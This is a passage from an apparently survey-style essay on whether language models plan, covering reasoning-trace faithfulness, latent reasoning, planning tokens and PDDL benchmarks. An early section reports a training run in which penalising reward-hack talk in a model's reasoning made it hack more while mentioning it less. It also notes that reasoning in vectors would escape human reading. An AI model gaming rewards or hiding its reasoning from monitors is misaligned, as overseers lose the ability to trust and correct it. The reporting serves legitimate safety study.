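Small models trained from scratch, like those in these experiments, may not resemble working ones, though Valmeekam and colleagues got largely the same results when they tried their maze training on Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model. Training on swapped traces shows that a model can learn to ignore their meaning, but not that models trained in the usual way do so. Editing the traces of models trained to reason in a particular field tests this more directly, and the results show that only some of what these models write affects their answers. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions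 as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026), false statements about parts of a molecule had little effect on the answers of two chemistry models, but replacing the entire trace changed about 30% of the answers that had been correct. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that corrupting certain late steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while corrupting neighbouring or random steps lowered it by about 2 points.

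### Whether the text reports the model's reasons

A trace can guide an answer without including everything that influenced it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that models that show their reasoning can leave out important influences on their answers.

An accident at Google shows how training can widen the gap. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task, to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

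In a small run that was not part of any production model, Google found that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

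The model evidently could take a shortcut without writing about it. But a model that needs written steps for a long calculation can't drop them all and still reach the answer, though it might write them in a form that people can't follow, as the models with jumbled traces did. The same may hold for a written plan. A penalty on the plan's wording could remove a simple intention from the text, but if the model had to work the plan out over many dependent steps, some of that work would still appear in the text.

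### Reasoning in vectors

If the gain comes from running the network more often, the steps need not be words. A method called Coconut feeds the vector from the top of the network back in as the next input, without choosing a token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that this could help because a vector could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a token commits the model to one continuation. A choice among 100,278 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, and a vector of 2,048 numbers can hold far more. Coconut's developers compare the process to breadth-first search, which explores every branch one step at a time. A model that worked this way could compare alternatives without writing any of them down.

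In theory, internal steps can do at least as much as written ones. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer, which runs its layers repeatedly, can carry out any deterministic computation that written steps allow, in the same number of iterations. Sometimes it needs far fewer. In the cups example, a loop could merge pairs of rearrangements at every position in each round, so 1,000 swaps would take about ten rounds instead of 1,000 written rows. The number of rounds must still grow with the size of the problem, and He and colleagues' limit applies to any fixed number of internal steps.

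Existing models may not use their vectors to calculate step by step. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that disturbing Coconut's vectors had little effect on its answers. The vectors seemed to act mostly as placeholders, and the model relied on shortcuts in the data. Like irrelevant maze traces, vectors can therefore accompany good answers without guiding them.

*Thinking Without Words* (2026) proposes a middle way, training models to reason in tokens that are not words, and suggests that these tokens can bring the same savings as vectors. So although long problems require more steps in sequence, the steps don't have to be in a human language. If a model reasoned in vectors or invented tokens, people could not read its reasoning, and researchers would need probes and causal interventions to find out whether it was planning.

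## Whether written reasoning separates strategy from detail

Reasoning traces often contain phrases that suggest hierarchical planning, but a model could learn these phrases from worked solutions without learning the structure behind them. For example, a model may write "let's try a different approach", do several lines of algebra, then write "wait" and start on something else. This meets the coarse-to-fine criterion only if the coarse step guides the details and stays in place when they change.

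### Sorting tokens by their wording

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reinforcement learning on outcomes brings out a real hierarchy. They divide each trace into planning tokens, which direct the reasoning, and execution tokens, which are everything else, such as arithmetic and substitutions.

The method for finding planning tokens starts by collecting sequences of three to five words from correct solutions and grouping those with similar meanings. It then counts how many solutions contain each group and keeps the most common fifth of the groups. The idea is that a phrase such as "let's consider the case" appears in solutions to all kinds of problems, while the details differ from one problem to the next. Any token inside a phrase from the remaining groups counts as a planning token.

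Wang and colleagues followed both kinds of token through the training of eight models and describe two overlapping phases. At first, the models quickly became more confident in their execution tokens. Later, their planning phrases became more varied, while accuracy and the length of the traces rose. The measure of variety is the entropy of the phrases,

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the share of phrase i among all the planning phrases a model writes. A model that always used the same phrase would have an entropy of 0, and one that used four phrases equally often would have an entropy of 2. The steps that followed a given phrase did not become more varied. Wang and colleagues conclude that models first learn to carry out steps reliably and then improve mainly by planning better. The pattern has exceptions, since several stronger models largely skipped the first phase and the base version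 of Llama-3.1-8B never moved on to the second.

They also tried directing the training signal at planning tokens. In the usual method, GRPO, a model writes a group of attempts at the same problem. Every token in an attempt receives the same score A, the attempt's reward minus the group's average. Their variant, HICRA, gives planning tokens a score of

A + 0.2 |A|

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and each correct attempt earns 1. The average reward is 0.25, so tokens in correct attempts score 0.75 and tokens in incorrect attempts score −0.25. For planning tokens, HICRA changes these scores to 0.9 and −0.2. HICRA did better than GRPO in 27 of 30 comparisons across five language models and six mathematics tests, with differences between −1.4 and +8.4 percentage points.

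These gains don't show that planning happens in these phrases. If a phrase unrelated to success appears once in each of the eight attempts, its scores under GRPO add up to 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0, so training makes it neither more nor less common. Under HICRA they add up to 2 × 0.9 − 6 × 0.2 = 0.6, so training makes it more common. The list also includes "wait" and "let me verify", and a model that writes these more often may just be checking its work more. For one of the five models, the results include Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers trained from the same base model without singling out planning tokens. It matched HICRA on four of the six tests, did better on one and did worse on one.

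### Common phrases and actual subgoals

A more basic problem with the classification is that it identifies planning by phrases that appear in solutions to many different problems. Such phrases can't contain much information about any one problem, but a subgoal usually does. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model writes "Maybe I can set k=b+c and m=a+d". Their list of planning phrases includes "maybe i can", so those words count as planning, while the substitution, which is the actual idea, counts as execution.

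The published list also includes single words such as "but", "so", "since" and "now", although the procedure starts from sequences of at least three words. Wang and colleagues give "so we add 5 to both sides" as an example of execution, yet its first word is on the list. They got nearly the same curves after removing 30% of the phrases at random, so the result doesn't depend on a few particular phrases, but a list of common connecting words might pass the same check.

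One piece of their evidence does not depend on the list. They had GPT-4o sort the models' failed attempts by cause, and errors of planning and strategy fell more during training than other errors. This supports the claim that strategy improved, to the extent that GPT-4o can tell a bad plan from a badly executed one. It doesn't show that the models wrote or followed a coarse plan, because a model can also reduce these errors by picking better steps one at a time.

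Other studies suggest that a token's wording is a poor guide to its importance. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. "The" was among the most frequent words at the positions where the two versions differed most, but they hardly differed at most of its occurrences. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026), a model's estimated chance of success rose in one problem when it switched strategy and fell in another when it made a mistake in a trigonometric equation, so a decisive token can be a detail. Strategic phrases can also appear when a model is making no progress. In an example from *Shorthand for Thought* (2026), backtracking and counterarguments dominated a failed trace, while a correct one had more checking.

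### Replacing one sentence at a time

Interventions show what a sentence does, whatever its wording. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, computing or expressing uncertainty.

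For each sentence S, the researchers had the model continue 100 times with S in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set they used the continuations that began with a sentence T of clearly different meaning. The importance of S is the difference between the two sets of final answers:

importance(S) = Σ p(a | T) log [ p(a | T) / p(a | S) ]

The sum runs over all answers a, and the result is zero if replacing S makes no difference. For example, suppose the model reaches the right answer in 80% of continuations with S and 40% without it, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The importance of S is then 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38 with natural logarithms.

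Sentences that made plans, expressed uncertainty or backtracked had more influence on average than those that recalled facts or computed. But when the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, computation mattered most. Both results would make sense if the model redoes much of the missing computation when it can continue reasoning. Removing a calculation would then change little unless the model had to answer before it could redo it.

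This is better evidence for levels of planning than a list of phrases, because it shows that sentences with different functions have different effects. But it comes from only 20 traces, on problems chosen because the model's success on them varied. Backtracking can also happen at either level, since "wait, I made a mistake" may lead to a new plan or just a corrected sum. And a sentence can influence the answer without organising the steps in between.

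The method may also underestimate the influence of some sentences. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that reasoning models often restate an idea after researchers have removed it. If researchers delete a plan at sentence 13, the model may restate it at sentence 15 and still use it to reach the same answer. The follow-up measure therefore keeps the idea out of the rest of the trace.

### Correcting a few tokens

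Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, intervened on single tokens. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, wrote the solution, while the larger Qwen3-8B, trained to reason, computed its own probabilities for every next token. Where the two disagreed sharply, the larger model chose one token and the small model carried on from there. The measure of disagreement was

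s = −Σ p_small(y) log p_large(y)

which is high when the small model favours tokens y that the larger one considers unlikely. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Who writes the solution | Share of tokens from the larger model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | None | 13.0% |
| Larger model takes over at random positions | 25% | 26.4% |
| Larger model writes the beginning | 25% | 25.7% |
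| Larger model takes over at sharp disagreements | About 4% | 29.1% |
| The same with a lower threshold | About 13% | 52.4% |
| Small model after training to reason, alone | None | 43.4% |
| Larger model alone | All | 78.1% |

The choice of position matters, since correcting 4% of tokens, at points where the two models sharply disagreed, helped more than correcting 25% at random positions or at the beginning. Shen and colleagues describe the decisive tokens as planning decisions. But they identified planning tokens with a list of keywords, including "first", "so", "if", "but" and "what", and counted numbers, mathematical symbols, brackets and single-letter variables as execution. Of the tokens that fitted either category, planning words made up 33.3% of the larger model's corrections, compared with 1.9% of the small model's own text. The other two thirds of those corrections were execution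 tokens. Correcting only the planning words, and then only the other tokens, would show which were responsible for the gain.

In one example, a small model had to find the total number of goals in a football match. Team A scores 4 goals in the first half and team B scores 2. In the second half, B scores four times its first-half total and A scores a quarter as many as B. The model took the quarter from B's first-half goals and got 1/2. It then added 4, 2, 1/2 and 8, got 13.5, and repeated itself indefinitely. With help, it checked what the sentence meant and reached 16. The correction was useful, but it fixed a misreading and didn't involve a choice of strategy. It may also have worked by moving the model into a more careful style of writing.

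Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that training changed the preferred token at only 1% to 4% of positions. When they replaced the original model's token with the trained model's at each of those positions, the original model matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. This match was guaranteed, because both models always wrote their most probable token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's text. The control is more informative, since substituting random alternatives did not help. In *Sparse but Critical*, inserting a small share of the original model's tokens into the trained model's output erased the gains from training. A few choices can therefore redirect a long trace. This is what you would expect of a plan, but also of any long calculation where one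 error ruins the rest.

### Subgoals inside a network

A written trace may omit some of what guides a model, so a network could also have levels of planning that its text doesn't show. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for such levels in a setting where they knew the subgoals. They trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a given order. Some agents moved through a grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The training data included what the agents saw and did, but not which location they were heading to.

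In the grid, a probe could read an agent's current subgoal from the network's activity, and more reliably as the agent revealed more of its route. The researchers then trained a matrix U for each subgoal and used it to change the vector e in the middle of the network:

e ← e + U e

With the matrix for blue switched on, the network produced the many small actions needed to reach the blue location, however the walls were arranged. When the researchers switched on several matrices in turn, it completed longer sequences of subgoals in orders it had never encountered. This meets the coarse-to-fine criterion better than any of the written traces, because the subgoal stayed fixed while the actions adapted to the walls. Each matrix works much like an option, a single choice that covers many steps.

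The researchers next trained a second network, the metacontroller, to produce and switch such matrices without being told the subgoals. It switched almost exactly when an agent finished one subgoal and started the next. When they trained both networks together from scratch, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. The division into subgoals therefore seems to come from what the first network had already learned by predicting actions.

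On new tasks with a reward only at the end, the original network succeeded about once in a million random attempts, too rarely for ordinary reinforcement learning to get started. Reinforcement learning applied instead to the metacontroller's choices reached a high success rate.

These networks had reusable coarse actions, but the experiments don't show that the networks could plan with them. Either the researchers or the metacontroller selected the next subgoal. The tasks also had clearly separate subgoals, and the networks were not language models. A language model may contain similar actions, but the coarse steps of a proof or a bug repair are much harder to label.

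### A network built with two levels

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, has two levels by design. It has 27 million parameters and solves grid puzzles such as Sudoku without writing any text. A fast, low-level module updates its state z_L several times, and then a slow, high-level module updates its state z_H once:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x), several times
z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

Here x represents the puzzle. The network repeats this cycle and produces a complete answer, which an outer loop can then improve by running the network again. Its developers describe the slow module as a planner, by analogy with the brain. They reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

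ARC Prize measured HRM's score at 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports that an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained in the same way, came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. The outer loop mattered much more. A single round of refinement added 13 points, and eight loops doubled the score of one. A later system, the Tiny Recursive Model, uses a single network of about 7 million parameters, and ARC Prize gives its scores as about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

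*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that after training, activity in the high-level module varied along many more dimensions than activity in the low-level one, while in an untrained network the two were nearly equal. But in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that the modules' roles changed between tasks, which you would not expect if the high-level module planned and the low-level one filled in details. In Sudoku, the high-level state held the developing solution. Freezing it early lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing the low-level state had almost no effect. In mazes, the low-level state held the route. Replacing it with the state from another maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from the fourth step on, while replacing the high-level state did little until the last step.

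Rodrigues and Kang also found that a transformer with only one state, run repeatedly, did slightly better than HRM on Sudoku. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, report that HRM can fail a puzzle with a single empty cell, and argue that it behaves more like it is guessing than reasoning. HRM's success is therefore evidence for repeated refinement, but provides little evidence about whether a hierarchy helps.

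### How to test a written hierarchy

One of Bogdan and colleagues' traces illustrates the strategy and detail that a test would have to separate. The problem asks how many bits (binary digits) the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which would give 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19.

| Sentences | What the model does | Role |
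|---|---|---|
| 6–12 | Multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20, then decides to check | Detail, then the start of a revision |
| 13 | Turns to converting the number to decimal and then to binary | New subgoal |
| 14–33 | Sets up the conversion and works out 419,430 | Detail |
| 34–41 | Finds the number of bits in 419,430, which is 19 | Second subgoal and its detail |
| 42–45 | Notices that 19 conflicts with 20 | Revision |
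| 46–62 | Checks both conversions | Subgoal and detail |
| 66 | Explains that leading zeros don't count | Revision of the first answer |

The expected accuracy fell between sentences 6 and 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13. The trace also looks hierarchical, since the model chose to convert the number before it did the arithmetic, and later repeated the arithmetic but kept the conversion. But the model may have reproduced a textbook solution with the same order.

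To find out, researchers could replace sentence 13 with another good subgoal: count the bits in the first digit, then add four for each of the others. This gives 3 + 4 × 4 = 19. The answer is the same, so a measure based on answers could miss the change, but the steps should be completely different. Bogdan and colleagues' measure of how one sentence affects later sentences would suit this purpose. A full test needs several kinds of change.

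| Change | If the subgoal organises the details | If the model only writes strategic-sounding prose |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the subgoal with another | The later steps serve the new subgoal | The later steps stay much the same |
| State the same subgoal without phrases such as "wait" or "let's" | The later steps stay the same | The later steps change |
| Write "let's try a different approach" but name no approach | The phrase has little effect until the model names one | The phrase helps as much as the original sentence |
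| Forbid the usual way of carrying out the subgoal | The model finds another way to reach it | The model drops the subgoal or ignores the obstacle |

In the last case, the researchers could forbid the model from writing out powers of 16. It could still convert the number by starting with 6 and repeatedly multiplying by 16 and adding 6, which gives 102, 1,638, 26,214 and 419,430. This change matters most because a model could pass the first test just by following the latest instruction in its input. To reach the same intermediate result by a different method, the model must keep the subgoal while changing the steps.

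The researchers would have to run each test many times on unfamiliar problems and keep the original subgoal from reappearing later in the trace. If the model kept returning to it anyway, the subgoal might already have been in the network's activity before sentence 13. They could then look for it there and try to change it, as Kobayashi and colleagues did with the coloured locations.

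## How well models plan when the plan can be checked

Researchers in automated planning give the model a formal problem and ask for a complete plan, and a program can then check every step. Nobody has to interpret the model's reasoning trace, where it is often unclear what would count as a plan. The check shows whether the plan works, but not how the model found it.

### One action in PDDL

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, divides a problem into two files. The domain file defines the kinds of objects, the relations that can hold between them and the available actions. The task file names the particular objects and gives the initial state and the goal. In a simple delivery problem, trucks carry packages between cities, and the domain file could define driving like this:

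```
(:action drive
  :parameters   (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect       (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The words with question marks are placeholders that a plan fills in, as in `(drive truck1 paris london)`. The truck must be in the first city, and a connection must lead from there to the second. Driving then adds the fact that the truck is in the second city and removes the fact that it is in the first, as in STRIPS. Without the part that begins with `not`, the truck would be in both cities at once.

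Suppose a truck and a package are in Paris and the goal is to have the package in London.

| Step in the plan | What must hold | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| `(load package1 truck1 paris)` | The package and the truck are in Paris | The package is in the truck and no longer in Paris |
| `(drive truck1 paris london)` | The truck is in Paris, which has a connection to London | The truck is in London |
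| `(unload package1 truck1 london)` | The package is in the truck, and the truck is in London | The package is in London |

A program called a validator checks the plan step by step. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) describes three checks: every line must be a correctly written action, each action's preconditions must hold in the state produced by the earlier actions, and the goal must hold at the end. If the plan omits loading the package, the validator accepts the drive to London but rejects the unloading. The validator gives no partial credit, so one impossible action makes a 300-step plan fail. It accepts any plan that works, even one very different from what a person would have written.

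### From five blocks to a planning competition

In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. Its Blocksworld problems, which involve stacking blocks one at a time, have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The models of the time could not solve them reliably. They did much worse on Mystery Blocksworld and other versions with disguised names, and some solved none of those. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, so many researchers concluded that language models matched familiar wording and could not plan.

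Debnath and colleagues tested how names affect planning in Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model. They took 40 Blocksworld tasks with shortest plans of at most ten actions and replaced a growing share of the names with meaningless ones, leaving the rules and valid plans unchanged. The model solved 67.5% of the tasks with the original names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. It always attempted a plan, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions as more names were replaced. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few tasks.

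A much harder test gave a different result for newer models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; since extended to a model from 2026) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Because the tasks were new, the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. Each model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and the validator VAL checked the result. Any valid plan counted, however long.

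For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Scorpion Maidu, which had won the competition's track for finding good but not necessarily shortest plans, solved the most tasks, 234. DecStar, the winner of the track for speed, solved 227, and LAMA, the usual baseline in studies of language models, solved 204.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | What the plan must do | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
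|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Have robots paint floor tiles in a pattern | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet and transmit data | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
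| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner. That is a small margin for a single attempt at each task, and the planners might have solved more with extra time or memory, so the result is better evidence of rough parity than of a lead. Even parity is a large change from GPT-3.5, which solved none of the same tasks, and GPT-4.1, which solved 20.

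The totals also hide large differences between domains. Gemini solved almost twice as many Childsnack tasks as Scorpion Maidu but about half as many Rovers tasks. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models did especially well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats.

Scrambling the names of all actions, relations and objects hurt some models far more than others. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 solved tasks to 93 and GPT-5 from 205 to 152, while GPT-4.1 lost all 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the test, lost only 14 of 245, but it wrote much longer reasoning to do so, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

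Several of the valid plans were longer than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5, for a Miconic task, had 1,729. The largest Blocksworld task in Corrêa and colleagues' set has 477 blocks, and the longest plan that LAMA found in that domain has 1,194 steps. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) misreports these figures as the language models' results, crediting them with solving Blocksworld tasks of up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,194 steps.

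The models also need far more computing power than classical planners. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy. Classical planners also still have a decisive advantage when the task calls for the shortest plan.

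Tests of other recent models are harder to interpret. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, gave models PlanBench problems in ordinary language. Gemini-3-flash solved 97% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems without a planner, while GPT-5.4 solved 33%. Over four sets of PlanBench problems, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% and the smaller, older GPT-5-mini 77%. GPT-5.4 is probably not that much worse at planning. The models may have reasoned for different lengths of time before answering. The grading may also have contributed, because another language model compared each plan with a reference solution, and La Malfa and colleagues warn that such judges can be unreliable.

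### Searching for a plan or knowing how to make one

Gemini's reasoning traces contain some general problem-solving, but also methods for particular domains. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This well-known method requires no search, always works, and takes at most two moves per block.

The recipe of clearing the blocks onto the table and building from the bottom up solves even the Sussman anomaly, a three-block problem that a planner working on one subgoal at a time fails to solve. It produces the shortest plan, which takes three moves. A model that has learned the recipe from its training text can therefore find this plan without accounting for how the subgoals interfere.

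On other tasks, the recipe uses more moves than necessary. If a tower of ten blocks is correct except that the top two are in the wrong order, taking those two off and putting them back in the right order takes four moves. The recipe takes nine blocks off and puts nine back, which takes 18. A validator that accepts any working plan scores both plans the same.

Searching and applying a recipe therefore meet different criteria for planning, even when they produce the same list of actions.

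| Criterion | Searching for a plan | Unstacking every block and rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Met: the goal decides when the search can stop | Met: the goal decides which towers to build |
| Prediction | Met: the searcher works out where candidate actions lead | Mostly not met: the model only has to keep track of where the blocks are |
| Comparison | Met: the searcher drops some routes and pursues others | Not met: the recipe prescribes the next move |
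| Control | Met if the route it found determines the actions it writes | Met if the model follows the recipe |
| Coarse to fine | Met only if the search starts with a simplified version of the problem | Met in form: the two stages come first, but the model may have learned them |

Following the recipe meets the lenient definition of planning but not the strict one. Its two stages form a kind of hierarchy, in which unstacking and building are the coarse steps and individual moves are the details. But if the model learned those stages from its training text, other people had already divided the problem, as a person does when writing the methods for a hierarchical task network.

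A long plan isn't good evidence of search either. In Miconic, a lift can fetch passengers one at a time by going to each passenger's floor, letting them in, going to their destination and letting them out. That takes at most four actions per passenger, so even the task with the most passengers, 470, can be solved in at most 1,880 actions, without any difficult decisions. GPT-5's 1,729-step plan could have come from this method, though it does show that GPT-5 could write a very long plan without an impossible step. All three planners solved every Miconic task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed nine. It probably failed more because it made mistakes in carrying out a simple method than because it couldn't find one.

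Scrambling the names was meant to show whether models plan or rely on familiar words, but a model can still recognise a familiar problem by its rules, which scrambling leaves unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro often did this. For example, it identified Sokoban from a grid in which an agent pushes things around, although every name was a random string. It also recognised Blocksworld, Floortile and Transport, and could then use whatever it had learned about them.

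But recognising the domain doesn't explain most of Gemini's success. Its traces never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, and it solved 141 tasks in those four domains with the original names and 134 with scrambled names. In the four domains it did recognise, the total fell from 104 to 97. If Gemini had depended on recalling methods for known domains, scrambling should have reduced its total much more in the domains it didn't identify. It could have recognised those domains without writing so, since traces can leave out important influences, but the similar losses make that explanation less plausible.

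*Analysis of Optimality* interprets the scrambled results as evidence that models simulate the logic of a problem rather than relying only on what is probable in text. That seems right for tracking states, since a model can't produce a long valid plan in random strings without working out what each action changes. But the results don't show how the model chose the actions. In Spanner, you can read the definitions, see that tightening nuts requires spanners, and decide to pick up every spanner before going to the gate. That decision takes some prediction, but the same method then solves every task in the domain. A model that worked it out from the definitions would have planned once, at a general level, and then carried out that plan.

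Sokoban is a better test of search. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and an early mistake can make the goal impossible. There is no simple rule for choosing safe pushes. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 tasks, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini's 15 successes are more interesting than its 45 in Spanner, but without its traces for these tasks, you can't tell how many required real search.

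Two other studies suggest that search is a weak point in at least some models. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) describes a game tournament among 27 models, 14 of which had accessible reasoning traces. Models can rely less on a fixed procedure when they play against an opponent. The search trees recovered from the traces indicated short-sighted planning.

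Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separately tested the abilities that planning requires in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave open models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Some questions ask whether an action can be taken now and what it would change. Others concern everything that could happen from a given state. A reachability question asks whether any series of actions could make a certain fact true. A landmark question asks which facts must become true at some point in every plan that works. For example, if the only ways to get coffee are to buy beans or buy a cup, having money is a landmark.

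The pattern of right and wrong answers fitted a statistical model with two separate abilities best:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are how much of each ability the question requires. Because the two factors multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If a model has a 0.9 chance of meeting one requirement and a 0.2 chance of meeting the other, its chance of answering correctly is only 0.18.

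One of the abilities mattered mainly for questions about single steps and improved with larger models and written reasoning. The other mattered mainly for questions about reachability and landmarks and barely improved. Huang and colleagues also ran the models in an agent program and told them to keep files of states to explore, states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers. This did not raise overall accuracy above that of ordinary written reasoning for seven of the eight models that could use the program properly.

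This matters for hierarchical planning because a landmark is a subgoal that every plan must reach. A model that can't identify landmarks would have trouble breaking an unfamiliar problem into subgoals, even if it checks each action correctly. It could still do well in a domain where it knows a recipe, since the recipe supplies the subgoals. The models in this study were much smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, though, so the gap may be narrower in the strongest models.

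Researchers could better distinguish searching for a plan from following a known recipe by inventing domains with rules the model hasn't seen and moves that can't be undone. They could also require plans close to the shortest possible length, which would penalise a model that unstacks ten blocks to swap two.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known argument about models and planning puzzles concerned a task where the recipe is in countless textbooks. In the Tower of Hanoi, you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg helps. To move n disks, you move the upper n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, and move the others on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

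M(n) = 2 M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

In the Tower of Hanoi, three disks take seven moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The method is fully hierarchical because each subgoal contains a smaller copy of the whole problem.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles at increasing sizes and checked every move with a simulator. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to zero on larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost no towers of eight disks. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy reached zero, the models also wrote less reasoning, although their token limits allowed more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. Many commentators took the results as proof that the models were only imitating reasoning.

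Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles require more text than the models could produce. At roughly ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, and the models had a limit of about 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves, models wrote correct programs for 15 disks. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, because six or more pairs of people cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. A model that correctly recognised this would still have scored zero.

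Unsolvability fully explains the failures on puzzles that had no solution, but the limit on output length explains fewer failures than supporters of that objection thought. A Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 2,550 tokens with eight disks and only about 41,000 with twelve, so a lack of space can't explain failures at eight. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) tested both objections. When models solved the tower a few moves at a time, which removes the limit on length, they still went wrong at around eight disks. On river crossings that have a solution, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

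The collapse on the tower was real for the models of early 2025, but it is weaker evidence about planning than either side assumed. The models could state the method and write a program for it, but they couldn't carry it out by hand for a few hundred moves. They did no better when given the algorithm, which also suggests that the problem was execution. GPT-5, released two months after the Apple study, later wrote its valid 1,729-step plan for the lift, which is longer than the solution for ten disks. A lift plan is more repetitive and probably easier to keep track of, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5 could have solved the tower, but it does show that a language model can produce a valid plan of this length.

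### Work without a goal test

A PDDL task has a goal written as a list of facts, and a puzzle has well-known rules, but in most professional work, part of the job is deciding what would count as a good result. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on such work in October 2026, using 11 tasks from its own staff, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

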